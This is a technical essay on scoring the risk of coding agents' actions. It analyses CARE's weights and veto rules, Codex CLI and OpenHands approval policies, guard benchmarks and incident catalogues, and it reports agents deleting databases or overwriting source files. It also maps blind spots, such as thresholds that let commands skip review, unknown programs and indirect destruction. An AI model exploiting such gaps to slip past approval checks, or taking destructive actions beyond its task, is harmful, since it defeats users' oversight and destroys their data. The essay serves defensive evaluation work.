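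The published rules use the program's name to decide whether a command reads or writes, which can be misleading. `cp` is on the list of writing programs, so `cp /etc/hosts .`, which copies a system file into the project, would count as writing to `/etc/hosts`. Its score would total 0.255, with 0.045 for the class and 0.21 for the path. That is high enough for a warning, which another rule, discussed below, turns into a block. `cat /etc/hosts` reads the same file and gets 0.03. Neither command changes anything in `/etc`, so blocking the copy would be a false alarm.

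The workspace row has the opposite weakness because it scores every path inside the project 0, so deleting the source code gets the same path score as deleting the build folder. The table also has no row for a user's ordinary files outside the project, such as photos in the home directory. CARE has separate pattern rules for commands that leave the workspace, which may cover some of these cases.

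### Known dangerous patterns

The fourth score comes from 139 rules, each describing a type of command known to be dangerous. Of these, 92 are based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and 31 on GTFOBins, a catalogue of ordinary Unix programs that can be used to get around security restrictions. Liu and colleagues wrote the other 16 for cases that neither catalogue covered. The largest group, with 32 rules, covers downloading a program and running it. Others cover stealing credentials, leaving the workspace, destroying data and gaining permanent access to the system.

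Each rule has a confidence value between 0 and 1, which CARE multiplies by a weight for the rule's origin. The weight is 1.00 for MITRE, 0.85 for GTFOBins and 0.60 for the researchers' own rules. If several rules match, CARE uses the highest result.

Weighting rules by origin makes a decision easier to audit, because a reviewer can look up why each rule exists. But the weight is a poor guide to how much harm a command would do. A rule the researchers wrote themselves can never score above 0.60, even if it describes a command that would wipe a company's database. A developer who adds rules for local dangers would need to change that weight or let those rules block a command on their own.

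### The weighted sum

CARE combines the four scores as follows:

**total = 0.3 × command class + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure**

A total below 0.15 means ALLOW, from 0.15 up to 0.35 means WARN, and 0.35 or more means DENY. Liu and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds by trying different values on commands outside the test set. They describe the total as a heuristic, not a probability, so 0.30 doesn't mean a 30% chance of harm.

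These thresholds belong to the default "balanced" mode. A strict mode lowers them to 0.10 and 0.20, and an "auto" mode raises them to 0.20 and 0.50. Liu and colleagues say the auto mode has a wider warning band, which sends more commands to a language model for review. But raising the lower threshold also lets some commands skip the review.

In auto mode, CARE would allow one of the paper's own examples without any review. The command uses `bash -c` to make a script run when the shell exits, a technique for keeping access to a machine. The class lookup matches `bash` to EXECUTION_CHAIN, and no other check finds anything, so the total is 0.18. That is a warning in balanced mode, where the model reviewer then blocks the command, but it is below the warning threshold in auto mode. A harmless command run through `bash -c` would presumably also get 0.18, because the score depends on `bash` and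 not on the command it runs.

### Scoring the sample actions

The total for copying the build to a server comes from another example in the paper, which uses `rsync` to copy a build folder to another machine. CARE puts `scp` in the same class as `rsync`, so the same total applies if the same pattern rule also matches. The other totals are calculated from the published tables, on the assumption that no pattern rule matches.

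| Action | Class | Path | Pattern | Structure | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ls` | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ALLOW |
| `rm -r build`, if DESTRUCTIVE | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | WARN |
| `rm -r build`, if WRITE_LOCAL | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | ALLOW |
| `scp -r build server:/srv/app` | 0.40 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.345 | WARN |
| `npm test`, if UNKNOWN | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.105 | ALLOW |
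| `mkdir archive && mv *.log archive/` | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | ALLOW |

The deletion has two rows because the published class table lists `rm -rf /`, which tries to erase the whole system, but not `rm` in general. If CARE treats every recursive `rm` as destructive, it will stop a routine cleanup. If it treats `rm` inside the workspace as an ordinary local change, the agent could delete the source code without a warning. The path score is 0 for both folders, so it can't distinguish the two deletions.

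The server copy's total is only 0.005 below the blocking threshold. The pattern rule for transfers between machines contributes 0.225 of that total. Without that rule, the total would be 0.12 and CARE would allow the copy. In the paper's example, the model reviewer judges the transfer safe and lets it run.

These totals only approximate what the program would do, because the published examples don't always follow the tables. In one example, a disguised command deletes the system's logs. Its class score is 0.95, although the table gives DESTRUCTIVE commands 1.00 and context can only raise the score. Its path score is 1.00, but the table implies 0.70. These differences don't matter in that example, since the total is 0.975 with the example's values and 0.90 with the table's, but they could matter for a command whose total is as close to a threshold as the server copy's.

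### What happens to an unknown program

The crude rule from the first section labelled `npm test` "unknown" and left the decision to the host. CARE replaces "unknown" with 0.35, which adds 0.105 to the total, and allows the command. Nothing in the result distinguishes a program known to be fairly safe from one CARE has no information about.

A test of different thresholds suggests how much depends on this. When Liu and colleagues lowered the warning threshold from 0.15 to 0.10, CARE stopped 46 more of the 220 dangerous commands in their main test, but also 70 more of the 329 harmless ones. (These counts are arithmetic on the published percentages.)

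Most of those commands probably came from unknown programs. An unknown program contributes 0.105 and a network program 0.12, both between the two thresholds. Raising the class weight to 0.4 lifts a lone network program to 0.16, above the usual threshold, but leaves a lone unknown program below it at 0.14. With that weight, CARE stopped only one more dangerous command and no more harmless ones, which suggests that few of the commands came from network programs. So the default threshold seems to keep false alarms low largely by letting unknown programs through.

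### Why CARE needs veto rules

The class, path and pattern scores can each add at most 0.30 to the total, and the structure score can add at most 0.10. DENY starts at 0.35 in balanced mode, so no single score can block a command. For example, `shred notes.txt` has the highest possible class score, but the file is in the workspace, so the total is only 0.30 if no pattern rule matches.

CARE therefore has three veto rules for commands in the WARN range. It blocks the command if any of these conditions holds:

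- A rule based on a public catalogue matches, with a weighted score of at least 0.80.
- The class score is at least 0.70 and the class is on a high-risk list, which covers destruction, privilege escalation, chained execution, persistence and sending data out.
- The command writes to a protected system path or accesses a secret file in any way.

The second rule blocks `shred notes.txt`. It would also block `rm -r build` if CARE puts that command in the destructive class. The third rule blocks the harmless copy of `/etc/hosts` and a command that displays cloud credentials, even though the latter command's total is only 0.255.

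Liu and colleagues call these rules "skip predicates", because a command that meets one skips the model's review. In the main test, 117 commands fell in the borderline WARN range, and the veto rules blocked 94 of them, leaving 23 for the model. The vetoes make no difference in the tests without the model, because those tests count every warning as a block.

The vetoes apply only to warnings, so they can't affect a command whose total is below the warning threshold, which is 0.15 in balanced mode and 0.20 in auto mode. The weakest evidence that can trigger a veto contributes 0.21, which is enough to reach the threshold in either mode. If a developer raised the threshold to 0.25, some vetoes would stop working even though their rules hadn't changed.

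The veto lists also have some odd gaps. RESOURCE_ABUSE scores 0.85, higher than PERSISTENCE, but isn't on the high-risk list. The path veto, as published, applies to reading "secret" files but not "critical" ones, although critical files score higher. It therefore doesn't stop someone from reading `/etc/shadow`, a critical file that stores users' scrambled passwords, though a pattern rule may well do so.

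### Three ways to combine flags

CARE's weighted sum is one of several ways to combine evidence. A designer could instead write a decision table, which lists the result for each combination of flags, or use the highest level that any flag indicates. The choice affects the result when evidence is moderate, missing or new.

| | Weighted sum | Decision table | Highest flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moderate flags | Can add up to a high result | Gives whatever result the designer chose for that pair | Stays moderate |
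| A missing value | Needs a number in its place | Needs its own row or a default | Needs a rank or a separate rule |
| Another flag turns on | Raises the total | Can raise, lower or keep the result | Raises the result only if the new flag is higher |
| The designer adds a new kind of flag | Changes the other weights, if they must sum to 1 | Doubles the number of rows | Leaves the existing flags' levels alone |

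Suppose a command has class and pattern scores of 0.60 each. Each score contributes 0.18, so either alone would produce a warning, but together they add up to 0.36 and CARE blocks the command. With the highest-flag method, the second score would not affect the result. Adding the contributions is useful when the scores reflect separate reasons for concern.

Sometimes, though, a sum counts the same reason twice. When a command appends to `/etc/profile`, both the class score and the path score are high because the command writes to `/etc/`. Neither score would reach the blocking threshold alone. Blocking the command is probably right, but it gets a higher total than `shred notes.txt` partly because CARE counts the write to `/etc/` twice.

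Adding up a score for each flag also can't single out a dangerous pair of flags if each has a moderate score. Reading a private file may be acceptable on its own, and so may using the network, but a command that does both could leak the file. A command that creates a file and uses the network may be an ordinary download. If reading private data and creating a file had the same score, both commands would get the same total. A decision table can rate the first command high risk and the second medium.

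A table that assigns a risk level to every combination of flags is precise, but it grows quickly as flags are added. Three yes-or-no flags produce 8 combinations and four produce 16, or 27 and 81 if each flag can also be unknown. Designers can shorten the table with veto rules, which are rows that each cover many combinations, such as "destructive, whatever the other flags are".

Changing a weighted sum can have effects that are harder to see. Suppose a developer adds a fifth score to CARE with a weight of 0.1 and reduces the other four weights by 10% so that all five still sum to 1. If the new score is 0 for the command that scored 0.36, its total falls to 0.324 and its result changes from DENY to WARN. The developer would have to choose the thresholds again.

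A short decision table with vetoes seems better for a host that has only a few yes-or-no flags, because a person can read every row and disagree with it. A sum makes more sense when the evidence comes in degrees, as it does for CARE, but even CARE needs vetoes to block some of the clearest cases.

### Codex CLI's decision table

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, uses a short decision table for MCP tools. According to Yao and colleagues, it skips the approval prompt only if the tool is non-destructive and is also either read-only or closed to the outside world. Written out, the rule looks like this:

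| Destructive | Read-only | Reaches outside | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes or no | yes or no | asks |
| no | yes | yes or no | runs the tool |
| no | no | no | runs the tool |
| no | no | yes | asks |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* confirms the first row. A tool that declares itself destructive always requires approval, even if it also declares itself read-only. OpenAI describes the rest more loosely, writing that Codex can ask for approval when an app's tool advertises side effects. The documentation therefore supports the veto but not the exact treatment of tools closed to the outside world.

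The code for an earlier version contains both parts. A change titled *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls* introduced the veto. Before that change, Codex checked the destructive hint only if the tool was declared not read-only, so a tool marked both read-only and destructive ran without a prompt. Asking the user is safer because the two hints contradict each other, although ignoring the destructive hint was a defensible reading of MCP, which defines that hint as meaningless for read-only tools.

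The revised code followed the same logic as the table, except when hints were missing. It prompted the user only if the destructive hint was explicitly true, or if the tool explicitly declared that it could make changes and reach the outside world. A tool with no hints met neither condition and ran without a prompt. In the version that Yao and colleagues examined, a tool has to be explicitly marked as safe to avoid the prompt, so one with no hints triggers it. This difference changes the result for the 26% of tools that had no hints in the census of the MCP registry described earlier.

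Published accounts disagree about how Codex treats tools without hints. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) lists them as running freely in "auto" mode, which matches the older code, but also says that Codex treats missing hints as the worst case. Yao and colleagues' account is more reliable on this point because it is based on the source code.

Assuming the worst about missing hints can cause unnecessary approval requests when a client also applies a veto. A Rust library on docs.rs replaces a missing destructive hint with "true" and a missing read-only hint with "false", following MCP's defaults. If a search tool's author set only `readOnlyHint: true`, the library would record the tool as both read-only and destructive. A client that applied Codex's veto would then ask the user before every search, because of a hint that the author had good reason to leave out. To avoid this, a client can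 check whether the tool is read-only before filling in the destructive hint, and apply the veto only to hints that the author set.

Codex's table covers MCP tools, and OpenAI's documentation describes separate controls for shell commands. The sample actions can still illustrate the table if each is treated as an MCP tool with accurate hints. Listing files is read-only, so it runs without a prompt. Deleting the build folder is destructive, so Codex asks for approval. Copying the build to a server makes changes and involves an outside system, so Codex asks for approval whether or not the copy overwrites anything. The test script could do almost anything, so accurate hints for it must assume the worst case, and Codex asks for approval. Creating a folder and moving log files into it runs without a prompt if the tool's author considers moving files non-destructive.

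Users can choose stricter rules. Vaughan describes a "writes" mode, added in July 2026, in which only read-only tools run without a prompt. This mode removes the exception for tools that don't reach the outside world, so moving the log files would require approval. Users also can't approve a tool for the whole session, so each change triggers a new prompt. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes settings that go further by making an app's destructive or outside-reaching tools unavailable. An example in OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* documentation requires a prompt for one server's tools by default but approves its search tool in advance. This lets a user correct hints that are too cautious for a particular tool without trusting the author's other tools.

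### OpenHands' threshold

In OpenHands, an analyser rates each action, and a separate policy, `ConfirmRisky`, requires the user's approval for any action rated at or above a threshold. The threshold is HIGH by default. If a developer lowers it to MEDIUM, the agent also needs approval for actions rated MEDIUM, which might include copying the build to a server. The policy has no equivalent of CARE's DENY, because even a HIGH action can run if the user approves it.

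UNKNOWN isn't part of the ranking from LOW to HIGH, so a developer can't choose it as the threshold. A separate setting, `confirm_unknown`, makes OpenHands ask for confirmation by default when an action's risk is UNKNOWN, as it might be for the test script. A developer who doesn't want these prompts has to turn them off explicitly. Handling unknown actions separately avoids CARE's problem of turning missing information into a moderately low number.

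The result is less cautious when several analysers rate the same action. OpenHands then uses the highest rating. Its developers thought averaging was a poor fit because the analysers all examine the same input, so their errors are likely to be related. The highest rating is also easier to audit because a reviewer can identify the analyser that caused the prompt.

When OpenHands combines the analysers' results, it returns UNKNOWN only if every analyser does. Otherwise, it ignores the unknown results and uses the highest remaining level. For example, suppose a pattern-based analyser can't assess a command and returns UNKNOWN, while the model that proposed the command rates it LOW. The combined result is LOW, and the command runs without a confirmation prompt.

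Adding an analyser can therefore remove a prompt, since the unknown command would have needed approval with the pattern-based analyser alone. For stricter environments, OpenHands has a `propagate_unknown` setting, which triggers a prompt if any analyser returns UNKNOWN. Given the doubts about self-ratings, this setting seems better whenever one of the analysers is the acting model, although it means a prompt for every command that the other analysers don't recognise.

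## How often is the resulting classification right?

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 shell commands, 220 dangerous and 329 harmless. Without the model that reviews borderline cases, CARE stopped 167 of the dangerous commands and 6 of the harmless ones, for a detection rate of 75.91% and a false-positive rate of 1.82%. (The paper gives percentages. The counts here and below are arithmetic on them.)

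On the same commands, a list of 22 keyword rules stopped 17.27% of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms. A four-layer checker the researchers rebuilt from the published analysis of OpenClaw stopped 57.27%, with one false alarm. CARE did much better than either, but it still let through nearly one in four dangerous commands.

The dangerous commands included 137 from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests that imitate attackers' techniques, and 71 from RedCode-Exec, a public benchmark of risky code for agents. The researchers added 12 well-known attacks. The harmless commands included 299 from NL2Bash, which pairs shell commands with English descriptions, and 30 everyday developer commands that the researchers added.

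The 549 commands come from a pool of 1,862, and the researchers used the other 1,313 to choose CARE's weights and thresholds. They kept all commands from the same template on one side of the split, because a template in these collections can produce several nearly identical commands, and a purely random split would have tested CARE on near-copies of commands it was tuned on. The researchers acknowledge that some overlap may remain, because Atomic Red Team labels its tests with techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, the source of most of CARE's pattern rules.

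### Detection by type of harm

| Type of harm | Dangerous commands | Stopped | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using up the machine's resources | 13 | 13 | 100% |
| Getting at credentials | 38 | 35 | 92.1% |
| Destroying data | 26 | 23 | 88.5% |
| Downloading and running a program | 5 | 4 | 80.0% |
| Gaining lasting access | 24 | 18 | 75.0% |
| Loosening permissions | 34 | 24 | 70.6% |
| Leaving the workspace | 80 | 50 | 62.5% |

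Commands that leave the workspace account for 30 of the 53 misses. They also make up more than a third of the dangerous commands, so the overall detection rate depends heavily on how many of them the test includes. If all seven types of dangerous command counted equally, the rate would be about 81%.

The groups are too small to compare precisely. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the counts, are 71% to 96% for destructive commands (23 of 26 stopped) and 38% to 96% for downloads (4 of 5 stopped). Liu and colleagues also call their type labels "silver", meaning that they are a rough diagnosis and not a verified reference.

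Three of the six false alarms were harmless copies from one machine to another, much like the sample action that copies a build to a server.

### What each component contributes

Liu and colleagues also switched off CARE's components one at a time and measured the change in F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision (the share of stopped commands that are dangerous), so it is high only if both are high. The full static version has a precision of 96.5% (167 out of 173) and a detection rate of 75.9%, which gives an F1 of 85.0%.

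| Version | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 | Change in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All components | 75.91% | 1.82% | 84.99% | |
| Without structure | 73.18% | 1.82% | 83.20% | −1.79 |
| Without known patterns | 60.91% | 0.30% | 75.49% | −9.50 |
| Without paths | 52.73% | 1.52% | 68.04% | −16.95 |
| Without command classes | 42.27% | 1.82% | 58.31% | −26.68 |

The command's class matters most, followed by the path, which fits the earlier point that an action's harm depends on its target as well as its kind. But the size of these drops is partly due to the formula. Removing a component can only lower a command's total, so if the thresholds stay the same, some commands will fall below them for that reason alone. New thresholds might recover part of the loss.

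The pattern rules account for 33 of the detections and five of the six false alarms. Removing only the MITRE rules eliminates those five false alarms but also loses 17 detections. Removing the 16 rules the researchers wrote themselves loses 15 detections and eliminates no false alarms. Per rule, the researchers' own rules did far better in this test despite their low weight, although they may suit these collections unusually well.

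### Moving the threshold

Liu and colleagues also tested the static version at six warning thresholds, including the default of 0.15.

| Warning threshold | Dangerous commands stopped | Harmless commands stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 213 (96.82%) | 86 (26.14%) |
| 0.10 | 213 (96.82%) | 76 (23.10%) |
| 0.15 | 167 (75.91%) | 6 (1.82%) |
| 0.20 | 143 (65.00%) | 6 (1.82%) |
| 0.25 | 106 (48.18%) | 6 (1.82%) |
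| 0.30 | 79 (35.91%) | 5 (1.52%) |

Lowering the threshold to 0.10 greatly increases both rates. Increasing the weight of the command class to 0.6 had exactly the same effect. With that weight, a program CARE doesn't recognise gets a total of 0.21 and can no longer go undetected, which supports the earlier suspicion that unknown programs explain most of the increase.

Raising the threshold to 0.20 makes CARE miss another 24 dangerous commands without avoiding any false alarms, because the harmless commands it stops have high totals. CARE's "auto" mode starts its warnings at 0.20, so it misses those 24 commands too.

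Even a threshold of 0.05 would miss seven dangerous commands. CARE scores an ordinary write inside the project at 0.045, so its scores don't separate these seven from everyday file work, and no usable threshold would catch them.

### Results on unfamiliar commands

Liu and colleagues then tried CARE on dangerous commands from other sources, each time with an equal number of new harmless ones. Detection fell to about 59% on 69 GTFOBins commands that use programs the researchers had set aside when writing their rules, and to about 56% on 123 commands from Exploit-DB, an archive of published exploits. Both rates are calculated from the published F1 and false-positive rates. Detection of disguised commands also differed by 14 points between one kind of disguise and another.

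The keyword list that did badly in the main test beat CARE on Exploit-DB. It stopped about 70% of the dangerous commands with 2 false alarms, while CARE had 11 false alarms. Published exploits often contain the same few conspicuous phrases, which are easy to match with a keyword list. A ranking of classifiers on one collection may therefore not hold on another.

False positives also rose, to between 8.94% and 15.94% in the three tests. This is partly because the commands were new and partly because the researchers had chosen 170 of the 547 harmless commands in the pool for their alarming words. One of these finds temporary files and removes them with `rm`. If CARE stopped the other harmless commands at its usual rate of 1.82%, it must have stopped roughly a quarter to a half of those 170.

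More typical work produced fewer false alarms. On 300 harmless tasks, such as counting entries in a log file, CARE stopped 7 commands, or 2.33%. When an agent had up to five turns per task, CARE stopped 16 commands in all, and the share of tasks solved fell from 65.33% to 64.33%. A coding agent that constantly cleans up files would probably have a false alarm rate nearer to the higher range.

In another test, a language model wrote 600 commands in response to prompts with a harmful aim. These commands resemble an agent's output more closely than entries in an exploit archive do. Without any guard, 449 of them ran successfully in an isolated test environment. When static CARE screened them first, 224 still ran, so it stopped only about half of the commands that would have worked.

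### When dangerous commands are rare

In the main test, 40% of the commands were dangerous. A real agent mostly lists files, edits code and runs tests, so the true share is probably far smaller. The detection and false-positive rates don't depend on that share, but the precision does:

**precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)**

Here b is the base rate (the share of all commands that are dangerous), d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. If b is 1%, d is 75.91% and f is 1.82%, the numerator is 0.0076 and the denominator is 0.0256. The precision is therefore about 30%, so about seven in ten stops are false alarms.

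| Base rate | Dangerous among 10,000 commands | Correctly stopped | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (as in the test) | 4,007 | 3,042 | 965 | 109 | 97% |
| 1% | 100 | 76 | 24 | 180 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 2 | 182 | 4% |

The last two rows have almost the same number of false alarms because nearly all the commands are harmless in both, but the last row has fewer dangerous commands to catch. A test set with similar numbers of harmless and dangerous commands hides the problem because it has few harmless commands for the classifier to get wrong.

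Liu and colleagues give the 1% calculation and describe F1 on their evenly mixed sets as a way to compare guards, not a forecast for a deployment. They think the true base rate can't be determined from public collections, so 1% and 0.1% are illustrations. Even at a base rate of 1%, the precision is uncertain because the false-positive rate was estimated from only six false alarms. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.8% to 3.9%, which puts the precision between 16% and 48%. With the higher false-positive rates from the unfamiliar commands, the precision would be 5% to 8%. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 would bring it down to 4%.

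The base rate can also change which version of a classifier looks best. In the test, removing the pattern rules lowers F1 by 9.50 points. But if 1% of commands were dangerous, removing them would raise F1 from about 43% to about 64%, because false alarms would lower F1 much more than they do in the test. This reversal depends on just five harmless commands, too few to justify deleting the rules, but it is a reason to distrust small differences in F1 from an evenly mixed test.

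A developer can calculate an upper limit on precision without labelling any commands. The limit is the base rate of dangerous commands divided by the share of all commands that the classifier stops. If at most 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous and the classifier stops 10% of all commands, at least nine in ten stops are false alarms, even if the classifier catches every dangerous command.

### Other tests, other dangers

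*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces TS-Bench, an independent test of single tool calls. A guard judges the next call in a recorded agent run before the call is executed. Unlike CARE, the guard is given the user's request, the earlier steps and the tool descriptions. The guards are language models that don't compute flags, so the results are evidence of how hard the judgement is, not of how well flags work.

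TS-Guard, a model the researchers trained for this task, did best overall. On the part of the test made from AgentHarm, a collection of malicious and harmless requests, it detected 96.95% of the dangerous calls and had an F1 of 90.16%. It also stopped 95 of the 206 harmless calls (46%), as calculated from the published accuracy. These false alarms lower F1 only slightly because 72% of the calls in that part are dangerous. In the part based on AgentDojo, where agents do office tasks and encounter planted instructions meant to divert them, TS-Guard stopped about 7% of the harmless calls.

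Other guards have done much worse on AgentDojo. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares seven methods there, with false-positive rates ranging from 36.68% to 89.81%. The two papers may have labelled their cases differently, so the gap doesn't establish that TS-Guard is five times better.

TS-Bench's safety labels depend on who caused the call. In the AgentHarm part, every call made for a harmless request is labeled safe by rule. For a malicious request, calls to plainly harmful tools are unsafe, and all other calls, even a search, are "controversial". In the AgentDojo part, a call is unsafe if it serves the planted instruction and changes something, and safe if it serves the user's task. If an agent misunderstood a harmless request and deleted the wrong folder, the deletion would therefore be labeled safe.

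TS-Guard's F1 score is 90.16% when calls labeled controversial are treated as dangerous. When Mou and colleagues treated them as safe, its F1 on the same calls fell to 55.92%.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) defines danger to include accidents. It collects 324 actions proposed by agents that operate a desktop computer, all under harmless instructions. People labelled an action unsafe if it would cause a significant side effect beyond what the task required. For example, if a user asks an agent to clear their YouTube history, deleting only the YouTube entries is safe, but deleting the whole browsing history is unsafe.

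The best guard, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labeled 79.9% of the actions correctly and caught about 69% of the unsafe ones. It did much worse on 58 actions from tasks in which the researchers had altered the computer's state to make a harmful shortcut tempting. On those actions, no guard had an average F1 above 0.48 across the three labels (allowed, unrelated and unsafe). Another guard, DeAction, had an accuracy of 84% on its developers' benchmark but 58% on this one, where it caught only 21% of the unsafe actions.

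| Test | What the classifier sees | What makes an action dangerous | Can an honest mistake count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The command and some facts about locations | It comes from a collection of attacks | Only if it resembles an attack |
| Mou and colleagues | The request, earlier steps, tool descriptions and the call | It serves a malicious request or a planted instruction | No |
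| Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan | The instruction, the screen and the next action | It causes a significant side effect that the task didn't need | Yes |

The detection rates of 76% in the first row and 69% in the last therefore measure different things. For a host where clumsy agents are the main concern, the last definition is the most useful, but it requires knowledge of the task, which a static classifier lacks.

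### Disagreement between labellers

An error rate also assumes that the reference labels are right. Labellers usually agree when the harm is plain. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), experts marking harmful steps reached a kappa of 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), labellers rating tool-call risk on a four-point scale gave exactly the same score in 91.5% of comparisons.

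People disagree more when the judgement is finer or harder. In *ATBench* (2026), three annotators studied 50 unsafe agent runs. Their answers matched the final label 84.7% of the time on what harm resulted, but only 67.3% of the time on how the agent had failed. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts judged the outputs of phone-operating agents and agreed on 85% of the 40 borderline cases.

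Disagreement of this size matters when the error rate is small. If labellers differ on about one tool call in twelve, as they did in *AgentBoundary*, the uncertainty in the labels is larger than CARE's false-positive rate. If two of CARE's six false alarms were really dangerous commands with the wrong label, that rate would drop from 1.8% to 1.2%.

Some benchmarks remove unclear cases. *AURA-Eval* (2026) dropped four samples because the scenario was ambiguous and another four because more than one label was defensible. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but a deployed classifier still has to classify such cases, so it may be less accurate in use than on the benchmark.

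More careful labelling can't always establish whether an action is dangerous, because that may depend on facts the command doesn't show. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two coding agents that deleted tables from production databases. The developers had created the tables shortly before as scratch space and meant to rebuild them, so the deletions were authorised and no production data was lost. A labeller who saw only the commands would surely call them dangerous.

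Stopping those commands would have been a false alarm if "dangerous" means that the action does harm. If it means that someone should have checked first, stopping them would have been correct, since nothing in the setup distinguished a scratch table from a critical one. The second meaning seems better for a host that asks the user, because a question is only a small interruption and the host can't know the outcome in advance. The first makes more sense for a host that blocks actions outright. Few benchmarks specify which meaning they use.

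### Attacks as stand-ins for mistakes

Liu and colleagues mostly labeled commands by where they were found. An attack can include steps that are harmless by themselves, such as listing users, so some of CARE's misses may be commands that a host would be right to allow. The larger problem is that agents acting without an attacker make mistakes that attack collections don't contain.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 confirmed failures of coding agents from public bug reports. The most consequential ones occurred during ordinary tasks, not deliberate misuse, and the paper concludes that existing benchmarks don't measure what breaks in practice. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of 199 incidents, also records many incidents without an attacker. These rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose from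 50 to 59. Part of the rise may come from wider use of agents and more interest in reporting their failures.

Data loss was the most common harm among the catalogue's incidents outside test environments, occurring in 32 of 72. In CARE's test, only 26 of the 220 dangerous commands (12%) destroy data. CARE stopped 88.5% of those 26, so giving them more weight would raise its overall detection rate. The higher rate would be misleading, because an attacker's destructive command tends to have a conspicuous target, such as the system's logs, while a deletion with the wrong path can look exactly like a correct one. The catalogue attributes 25 incidents to a wrong target, meaning the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount.

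*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits involving agents' access to files. Writing was the most common operation, at 44%, and included replacing source code with placeholders and emptying files. Deletion followed at 39%, and leaked secrets made up the other 17%. Of the cases where it was clear whether the data could be recovered, 40% involved a permanent loss of at least some of it.

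Only 42% of those reports involve harm outside the project, so most of the damage was presumably inside it. Because CARE treats paths inside the project as harmless, it would probably give no warning if an agent copied a placeholder over a finished source file. If the agent used an editing tool instead of the shell, the action wouldn't reach CARE at all.

Incident reports can't provide a detection rate for such mistakes because they leave out the many similar commands that did no harm. Measuring that rate would require a large sample of ordinary agent sessions, and labellers who know what the user asked for and what was on the disk. Most commands in the sample would be harmless, so the labellers would have to read thousands to find a few dozen dangerous ones.

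## How can an action destroy something without being flagged as destructive?

Indirect destruction is the loss of data through an action that doesn't itself look like a deletion, and it can happen without an attacker. A destructive flag derived from the action's text can miss this loss because the text may not include the information needed to recognize it. The cases below differ in where that information is.

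| Where the information lies | Ordinary example | What the command shows |
|---|---|---|
| In another program | `npm test` runs a script that empties a database | The name of a script |
| In the files already on the disk | `cp draft.md report.md` replaces a finished report | A copy |
| In the target | `rm -rf "$DIR/"*` runs while the variable `DIR` is empty | A deletion, but not what it deletes |
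| In what happens later | An edit shortens the time that a server keeps its logs | A change to a text file |
| In the rights the agent holds | A cloud key for uploading web pages can also delete backups | No request for more rights |

### When another program does the damage

Two projects might each define a script named "test" in their configuration files. In project A, the script is `node check.js`, which runs the program in `check.js`. In project B, it is `node setup.js && node check.js`. `setup.js` empties the orders table so that every test run starts from the same state, which is common practice.

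In both projects the agent proposes `npm test`. The text is identical, so both actions get the same flags and the same result: "unknown" under the crude rule, and ALLOW from CARE if it doesn't recognise `npm`. A more thorough checker could keep reading:

| What the checker reads | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| The command | `npm test` | `npm test` |
| The project's configuration | Runs `check.js` | Runs `setup.js`, then `check.js` |
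| The scripts | Compare results with expected values | Send `DELETE FROM orders` to the database named in `DATABASE_URL` |
| The value of `DATABASE_URL` | Not used | The test database, or the one that customers use |

The configuration shows a difference between the projects, but the name `setup.js` sounds as harmless as `check.js`. The deletion appears only in the script's code, and even from that code the checker can't determine whether the deletion would do harm. Deleting data from a test database is harmless, and developers may do it dozens of times a day. But if someone pointed `DATABASE_URL` at the live database to investigate a complaint and forgot to change it back, the next test run would delete real orders.

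A checker that read the scripts could correctly flag project B's tests as destructive, but the user would then get a prompt for every test run. To prompt only when live data is at risk, the checker would also have to identify which database is live, and it can't do that by reading the code unless somebody has written it down.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026), which presents a checker called CAPER, describes two similar cases. In one, the user asks the agent to migrate a database with `make migrate`. The `make` program runs whatever commands the project's build file lists under `migrate`, and here they also drop three tables. In the other, a compiled deployment tool replaces the source code in `src/app.js` with a comment. Claude Code's Auto Mode, which can approve actions without asking the user, let both commands run. The user had requested each command, so comparing it with the request wouldn't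 have revealed the problem. CAPER blocked both because it ran them in a sandbox first.

Installing a package can also run code that comes with it. Liu and colleagues include `pip install -r requirements.txt` among the harmless commands in CARE's test, which is a fair label for nearly every use. But the command only names a file that lists the packages, so a checker would have to download them to find out what their code does during installation.

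*Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a scanner that reads agent skills in advance, including code that a script stores as text. The scanner doesn't recover code that a script assembles while running or fetches from the network. In one test, it also missed a vulnerability in which a skill manager fetched content during installation and the agent loaded it as instructions in later sessions.

### Why no checker can always be right

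Reading more files would catch many of these cases, but reading has a theoretical limit. In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. A checker can easily test whether a program's text contains the word DELETE, but by Rice's theorem it cannot always determine whether the program clears the database.

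The proof can be adapted to the database example. Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether a program clears the database.

1. Take any program P that doesn't touch the database.
2. Write a new program that runs P and then clears the database.
3. The new program clears the database if P finishes, and never does so if P runs forever.
4. The perfect checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether P finishes.

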